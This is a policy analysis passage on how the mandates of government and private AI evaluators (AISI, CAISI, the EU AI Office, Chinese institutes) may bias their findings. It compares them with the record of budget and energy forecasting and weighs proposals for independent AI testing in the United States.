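The International AI Safety Report reviews research by others and runs no tests. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and AISI supplies its secretariat. AISI's *Fourth progress report* lists the interim version, published in May 2024, among the institute's own publications. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the group of about a hundred experts who write the report. An advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

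The International AI Safety Report may overstate the risks, because experts who choose to work on AI safety may already believe that the risks are large, much as the organisers of Team B chose people who distrusted the CIA. The report is also likely to be cautious and out of date, because it must satisfy many readers. For example, after the writers had finished the January 2025 edition, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were much better than earlier ones, and Bengio had to add a note about them. From late 2025 the team issued shorter updates between editions. Overstatement is harder to check than delay, because most of the harms the report discusses have no agreed date or measure.

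The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, assesses whether a model presents a "systemic risk" under the AI Act of 2024. Developers of such models must do extra testing and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model presents a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to dangerous models that fall below this threshold. The fixed number leaves officials little room for bias, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

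The European AI Office both enforces the EU AI Act and promotes the use of AI in Europe, so its mandate could bias its assessments in either direction. Fear of a scandal could lead it to classify too many models as risky, while its interest in promoting AI could lead it to classify too few. Outsiders have very little evidence for judging its classifications, because it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026 and must keep the information it obtains from companies confidential.

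### Chinese assessments

Several Chinese state bodies assess AI for different purposes. The Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content, requires developers to register chatbots before offering them to the public. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk for these services, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A service passes only if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers are acceptable. CAISI, following the American Action Plan, treated it as a flaw when Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, whereas a Chinese examiner could fail a model for contradicting them. Both governments can score the same answers accurately and reach opposite verdicts because each decided in advance what counts as a bad answer.

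Comparisons of Chinese and American models come mainly from state-backed research institutes. In December 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city government supports, ranked more than 100 Chinese and foreign models. When people judged the answers, with an emphasis on Chinese-language ability, ByteDance and Baidu models came first and second, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. On tests with fixed answers, OpenAI and Google led. One would expect this pattern if a national interest influenced the judges, and it resembles Murrie's finding that forensic experts drifted furthest on the ratings that left them the most discretion. However, the Chinese companies' models may simply write better Chinese. The academy also reported that leading Chinese models remained significantly behind the best foreign ones on complex tasks, a finding that an institute promoting Chinese models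 would have had reason to omit.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, examined the risks of leading American and Chinese models in July 2025. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", the level at which it considers a risk unacceptable. A lab trying to make Chinese AI look safe could have faulted only the American models. Other officials have sounded more worried. Martin notes that the Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced concerns about AI and cybersecurity similar to those of Western agencies.

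### Joint tests and the differences that method makes

Joint testing can help separate the effect of an institute's mandate from that of its methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. For that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in test setup could change the scores. None of the three had an obvious reason to prefer a particular score for that model, so the exercise gives an idea of how much results can differ because of method alone. A gap between a Chinese and an American assessment would have to be larger than that for the mandate to be the likely cause.

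The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and according to NIST it has published a list of key practices and open questions. Shared practices should reduce the differences between assessments that are caused by method, making any remaining effect of a mandate easier to see. They could also lead all the other members to adopt one country's choice of questions.

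### The expected errors compared

| Body | Mandate | Question asked | Funder | What it publishes | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Inform governments about AI risks | What is the most a model can do? | UK science department | Trend reports and selected tests | Capabilities too high |
| NCSC | Warn of cyber threats and reduce them | What will attackers do? | UK government | Brief judgements, partly from secret sources | Harm too great, too soon |
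| CAISI | Promote American AI, warn about Chinese AI | How far behind are Chinese models? | US Commerce Department | Mostly tests of Chinese models | Lag too long |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science for governments | What does the evidence support? | Chiefly the UK, through AISI | The whole report | Risks too high, capabilities out of date |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act, promote AI | Does the law's risk category apply? | EU budget | Rules and guidance, with company data confidential | Unclear, as its two roles conflict |
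| Cyberspace Administration of China | Control online content | Does a chatbot give forbidden answers? | Chinese state | Lists of registered services | Political risks too high |
| Beijing and Shanghai institutes | Advance Chinese AI research | How capable and how risky are the models? | Mainly national and city governments | Rankings and papers | Chinese models too strong and too safe |

Capability lag allows the best comparison between two of these assessments, because CAISI and AISI both measured how far the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed on cyberattack tests. CAISI would be expected to report the longer lag, but its figure was about four months, while AISI's range for open-weight models, led by GLM-5.2, was four to seven months. AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune them for the evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now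 match frontier cyber performance*. CAISI and AISI are partners, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations would be.

AISI's growth estimates also contradict the error expected from an institution's mandate, while the Beijing ranking and the delay in the International AI Safety Report partly confirm it. It is too early to judge the NCSC's 2028 forecast, and the EU AI Office's record is too short to assess. The Cyberspace Administration's tests measure compliance with a rule, so there is no outcome to check them against.

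Private evaluators are a useful check on all these bodies, though they have missions and funders too. METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophes, is funded mainly by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs those companies for early access. In 2025 it published an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, even though its donors and staff are probably more inclined than most people to believe in rapid progress. Epoch AI built its FrontierMath benchmark with money from OpenAI, and disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on it.

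The private groups are not fully separate from the public ones either. AISI borrowed METR's method for measuring time horizons, used METR's data in one of its estimates of the gap between open and closed models, and took some figures on model size from Epoch AI. When a government institute and a private one agree about the pace of AI, it may be partly because they use the same numbers.

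## Institutional remedies and the evidence that they work

Government institutes have tested AI models for only three years, too short a time to show which institutional arrangements keep assessments unbiased. Budget offices are much older, and several with different arrangements forecast the same economy every year. Statisticians later publish the actual figures, so the forecasts can be checked.

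### Budget forecasts

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the national pension system, forecasts the economy to judge whether payroll taxes will cover future pensions. *Explaining Bureaucratic Optimism* (Krause and Corder, 2007) compared the two agencies' forecasts from 1979 to 2003 at six forecast horizons. OMB's long-range forecasts were more optimistic than SSA's, and the difference grew the further ahead they looked.

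Krause and Corder argue that an optimistic forecast pleases politicians now but damages the agency's reputation only when it fails, and that unstable organisations give less weight to damage that is years away. Suppose that a stable agency discounts future damage by 5 percent a year and an unstable one by 20 percent. If a forecast will fail in one year, the stable agency gives the damage 95 percent of its full weight and the unstable one gives it 80 percent. If the forecast will fail in five years, the weights are 77 and 33 percent, so the two agencies' five-year forecasts should differ much more than their one-year forecasts.

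*Forecast Bias of Government Agencies* (Krol 2014) compares OMB's forecasts with those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the average of private forecasters. It uses Elliott and colleagues' method, which allows forecasters to treat overestimates and underestimates as unequally bad. OMB overestimated economic growth by 5 percent in its two-year forecasts and 14 percent in its five-year forecasts, while CBO and the private forecasters underestimated it. Krol thinks the agencies' incentives explain this, since a high growth forecast lets politicians avoid unpopular tax rises and spending cuts. But OMB also assumes that the president's programme will pass, so some of the gap comes from different policy assumptions. Most earlier studies found that the agencies had similar biases.

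Official budget forecasts are often too optimistic outside the United States too. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications*, studied forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead, according to NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011). The British and American three-year forecasts were too high by about 3 percent of GDP, roughly the size of the average deficit, and officials in both countries kept predicting that the deficit would disappear.

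The 2008 financial crisis surprised nearly everybody, so errors like these don't prove that governments were less honest than other forecasters. To test whether they were, Frankel and Schreger (*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, 2016) matched official forecasts with private ones made within two months of them. Their growth comparison covers up to 26 countries and their budget comparison up to 12. A positive error in the table means the forecast was too optimistic.

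| Forecast | Official error | Private error | Official minus private | Private error as a share of official error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Growth, one year ahead (points) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 65% |
| Growth, two years ahead (points) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 89% |

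Private forecasters made almost the same error as governments when predicting growth two years ahead, so most of that error arose because neither group knew enough. Private forecasters were much more accurate than governments about the next year's budget balance, a figure that finance ministers have to defend in public.

The gap between official and private forecasts can also be measured more precisely than the error in official forecasts. The average official error for growth one year ahead, 0.47 points, has a standard error of 0.49, so luck could have produced it. The gap of 0.16 points has a standard error of only 0.03, because a recession surprises both groups and the shared error cancels out. When officials were unusually optimistic compared with private forecasters, they were also more likely to turn out too optimistic, so the gap served as an early warning. But private forecasters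 read official forecasts and may copy them, in which case the gap understates the government's bias.

### Chile, the euro and fiscal councils

In 2000 Chile gave independent expert panels the job of estimating the long-run trends that its budget rule depends on. Frankel credits this arrangement with keeping official forecasts from becoming too optimistic, even in booms.

Frankel and Schreger's later country figures make the case look weaker. Chile's one-year budget forecasts were too pessimistic by 0.86 percent of GDP, but private forecasters were too pessimistic by 0.94 percent, so the caution wasn't unique to the government. On growth, Chilean officials were too optimistic by 0.35 points and private forecasters by 0.09, a gap wider than the average for all countries. Canada, which also uses independent forecasts, was too pessimistic about its budget by 0.86 percent of GDP, and private forecasters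 by 0.82. The panels may still have helped Chile save during its boom, but the figures don't show that they made its forecasts more honest than private ones.

Countries also choose their own institutions. A government that wants honest forecasts is more likely to give the job to independent experts, but it might have forecast honestly without them. The same problem affects the evidence on fiscal councils, the public bodies that check a government's budget plans. Since 2013, EU law has required euro countries to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues reported for the International Monetary Fund in 2018 that countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, but careful governments could account for part of that association.

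Independent bodies can still make the same mistakes as other forecasters. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, founded in 2010 to take forecasting away from ministers, predicted for years that productivity growth would recover, but it didn't. Distance from national politics doesn't always prevent political bias either. Frankel and Schreger cite research by Merola and Pérez, who found that the European Commission's budget forecasts were no better than those of national governments and were subject to similar political influences.

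The euro's budget rule, which limits deficits to 3 percent of GDP, perversely encouraged optimistic forecasts. Governments accepted the rule as a condition of joining the currency, whether or not they wanted honest forecasts. Between 1999 and 2007 they were very reluctant to forecast a deficit above the limit, but private forecasters were not. In 2000, for example, the Greek government forecast a deficit below 2 percent of GDP for the following year and a surplus within three years. The deficit was 4 to 5 percent, and the government issued new optimistic forecasts in response. When officials face penalties for bad results, they have a reason to forecast good ones, unless somebody else makes the forecast.

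### Legal independence

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the closest thing in technology forecasting to an independent budget office. Congress created it in 1977, inside the new Department of Energy, after years in which the Federal Energy Administration had both run energy policy and forecast its results. The president appoints the EIA's administrator, with Senate confirmation. The administrator doesn't need approval from anyone else in the department to collect and analyse data, or from any other federal official to publish forecasts.

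Nobody can observe what the EIA would have forecast without that law. Its errors have not followed an obvious political interest, since it underestimated shale oil and gas as well as wind and solar power, but independence did not end its cautious methods. The law bars an administration from editing forecasts but sets no staffing level, so an administration can still leave the agency with too few people to write them. ProPublica reported in 2025 that more than 100 of the EIA's roughly 350 employees had left and that the agency would not publish that year's *International Energy Outlook*.

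The SSA's actuaries had even stronger protection, as since 1996 the law has allowed the head of the agency to dismiss the chief actuary only for cause. Yet Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, found that the actuaries' forecasts became biased. The errors were roughly balanced until 2000 and then mostly made the pension funds look healthier than they were, mainly because retired people lived longer than the actuaries expected and so drew more in pensions. Death rates among 85-year-old men fell by 0.3 percent a year in the 1990s and by 2.6 percent a year in the following decade. Only one of the 29 ranges that the agency published for men's remaining life expectancy at 65 in 2010 included the true figure.

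In a companion article, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), the same three researchers drew on interviews with people throughout the forecasting process. They concluded that the actuaries had tried so hard to shut out political pressure, during a fierce debate over Social Security's future, that they also shut out evidence. The actuaries often ignored the advice of their own panel of outside experts and kept much of their data and method secret. Their procedure also left plenty of room for unnoticed bias, because for each forecast they chose 210 rates of decline in mortality, one for every combination of five age groups, two sexes, seven causes of death and three scenarios.

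The actuaries' reluctance to assume that the rapid gains in life expectancy would continue looks wiser now than it did in 2015, because American life expectancy hardly rose in the 2010s and fell sharply in the pandemic. That doesn't excuse ranges that missed the actual value 28 times out of 29. Those misses also complicate the comparison with OMB, because Krause and Corder had treated the SSA as the stable agency that guards its reputation.

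### Separating promotion from regulation

In 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. The research agency's forecasts of nuclear capacity remained far too high, but the split seems to have improved the assessment of accidents more.

Before it was abolished, the AEC commissioned a large study of reactor accidents under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The NRC published the final version in 1975 with a reassuring summary that compared the risks from reactors and meteorites. Under pressure from Congress, the NRC later appointed an outside panel, which reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The AEC had kept its unwelcome accident estimates secret for eight years, so the NRC's response was a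 real change, though Congress deserves some of the credit.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited much of its staff, even though Congress had changed those employees' task.

### Dissent and competing estimates

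The Air Force's dissents in the National Intelligence Estimates let readers see how much forecasts of Soviet missiles depended on who made them, years before anyone could count the missiles. Comparing official and private budget forecasts also lets readers see how much a forecast depends on who made it before the outcome is known.

Recorded dissent helps only those who read the document that contains it. The secret 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded the Energy Department's dissent about the aluminium tubes. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts, so its readers would have had no reason to give the minority extra weight.

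A competing estimate also has to use independent inputs. CBO makes its own forecasts of the pension funds, but Kashin and colleagues point out that it used the SSA's population forecasts, so it would have repeated the SSA's mistake about life expectancy. Outsiders can also bring their own bias, as Team B did when its organisers recruited people who already distrusted the CIA.

### Audits, fixed methods and scorekeeping

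Outside auditors have a good record of finding problems, but they often find them late. GAO identified the main weakness in the Project Independence forecasts in 1976, after the government had used them to set its energy goals. The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's chip target two years after the Chips Act passed. Auditors also need somebody to act on their findings, and the SSA's advisory panel had nobody to do so.

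The best evidence for committing to methods in advance comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the next 25, after researchers had to register their main measure of success before seeing the results. Better standard care may explain some of the drop, because it leaves a new drug less room for improvement. But because the drop is so large, many of the earlier successes probably depended on choosing the measure after seeing the results.

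Fixing a method in advance can also lock in its errors. The EIA assumed year after year that tax credits would expire, and its wind and solar forecasts stayed too low. An agency can avoid part of this problem by writing down in advance when it will change the method.

Scoring past forecasts would expose such habits. The SSA has made its forecasts since 1942, but nobody published a systematic evaluation of them until Kashin and colleagues did. By Krause and Corder's reasoning, regular scoring should reduce optimism because agencies would face embarrassment over their errors sooner. There is little direct evidence that it does. CBO and the EIA publish their forecasting records, but agencies willing to do so may have been more careful to begin with.

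### What each remedy would ask of an AI evaluator

A mandate can affect an AI evaluation's choice of models, choice of tests, scoring and announcement, and no remedy covers all four equally well.

| Remedy | What it would require | Main cost | Points protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | A right to publish without anyone's approval | Less contact with the officials who act on the results | Announcement, and to some extent models tested |
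| Separating promotion from testing | A different office to help American companies | Companies have less reason to share unreleased models | Models tested, announcement |
| Dissent and competing estimates | A second evaluator with its own tests and equal access | Secret models pass through more hands | Tests chosen, scoring |
| Outside audit | Auditors with security clearances and the raw results | Time, and some risk of leaks | All four, but usually too late |
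| Methods fixed in advance | A dated plan naming models, tests and weights | Tests become too easy before anyone uses them | Models tested, tests chosen, scoring |
| Scoring past forecasts | Numerical predictions with dates | Embarrassment, and eventually some disclosure of results | Scoring, and claims made in announcements |

CAISI already commits to its tests in advance, which is the easiest of these measures to adopt because it requires no new law and reveals no secrets. It could do the same for its choice of models and the wording of its headline finding. It could also use the capability lags it measures to make forecasts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so if the eight-month lag that CAISI measured in May persists, a Chinese model should match GPT-5.5 around the end of the year. CAISI could have published that date with a probability, so that anyone could check the forecast later.

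The government's system for reviewing American models before release has few of these protections. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a secret set of cyber tests. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. Participating developers let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the order gives GAO no role and doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

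The five Democratic senators who complained about opaque standards also asked the administration nine questions in their August 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked what public standards it uses, which agencies evaluate risk and which decide, whether independent experts may take part in the benchmarking, and how it will treat developers with similar models alike. The answers would show which of the four points have any protection. The senators also asked how a company can rebut a finding, which would be a form of recorded dissent. But only companies would use it, and they will object to findings that a model is dangerous but not to mistaken findings that one is safe.

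Ten days later Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the removal of two CAISI directors, the deletion of documents about its testing agreements and the block on its reports. These questions concern the announcement of results, where measurement methods offer no protection.

### The proposals of October 2026

Mingyan Liu's memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, starts from the fact that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges who has crossed it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should do the testing. These nonprofits work for government agencies under long-term contracts and may take little outside work, so AI companies don't pay them. They would report whether a model exceeds the threshold, or that the result is undetermined, and the NSA's director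 would still decide.

The plan has a precedent in the government's approval of cloud computing services, where outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk. The plan's main benefit would be a written assessment from outside the deciding office. If the director overruled the assessors, there would be a record of it, and an auditor with a security clearance could ask why.

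The proposal would protect the scoring but little else. The same agencies would still write the tests, companies would still volunteer their models, and the reports would be secret. The research centres would also depend on money from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Liu concedes that the centres "are not perfectly insulated". Prendergast's model of "yes men" applies as much to a contractor hoping for next year's work as to an employee hoping for promotion.

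Liu estimates that the proposal would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year, in the version on the Federation of American Scientists' page *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). CAISI's $10 million comes out of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, according to a letter from House members (2026). One of Liu's reasons for not using CAISI is that it has too little money and too few staff to finish evaluations within 30 days. Congress could give CAISI the same money, which weakens that argument. Liu's other, stronger reason is that the order keeps authority among national security agencies, and CAISI isn't one.

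In September the Federation had published a different plan, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. This addresses the problem that Murrie's forensic experts illustrate, in which a client can pick a sympathetic assessor whose judgment then shifts in the client's favor. But because the scheme is voluntary, companies with the most to hide could stay out. It also does more to protect the results from industry influence than from White House influence.

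Garcia and Siegel Singh chose private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to keep federal agencies independent. One of these, *Slaughter*, arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If Garcia and Siegel Singh are right, Congress could still give an AI evaluator the same freedom to publish as the EIA, but might not be able to protect the evaluator's director from dismissal.

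A statute could at least give CAISI more stability. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the office in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI has had three heads since April, and Krause and Corder's theory implies that an unstable office will care less about its long-term reputation. But a permanent office with the same mandate would still have to promote American AI. The laboratory proposed in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, has the same problem, because it would be independent of commercial interests but its tasks would include ensuring that American companies remain the trusted source of AI worldwide.

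Foreign institutes could provide competing estimates, as the British institute did for Kimi K3. But the administration has not released its framework, so outsiders don't know whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, American officials would have no outside estimate of an unreleased American model to compare with their own.

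### The case against independence

An assessor can lose its audience because it is independent. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress set up in 1972, won respect for its reports. But they often took more than a year, and many members of Congress felt they could do without them. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the office, which cost about $20 million a year, and it closed. No ministry or industry depended on it enough to defend it.

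Isolation would hurt an AI evaluator more, because it needs access to secret models as well as money. Its results are also most useful while officials are deciding what to do. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models over a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to the senators' letter, officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak finding, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. Technical staff close to the decision could advise officials on how serious such a finding is, but a detached institute's report, even an excellent one, might not appear until a month later.

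The White House has made a version of this argument. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders nearer to the decisions. That may be true, but the administration has also halted much of CAISI's publishing, which makes the explanation harder to believe.

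An evaluator's closeness to decisions is separate from its freedom to publish. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd urged the administration to let CAISI both work alongside the NSA and publish. Some secrecy would still be necessary, because publishing the test questions would spoil the tests and a detailed report on a successful attack could help criminals. An evaluator could publish its scores and methods after a delay and withhold the questions and the details of attacks.

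The harder problem is access to companies' models. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary and did not cover every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Since companies can stop cooperating after a harsh report, a more independent CAISI might soon have less to test. The EIA doesn't have this weakness, because federal law requires energy companies to answer its surveys and lets the government fine those that refuse.
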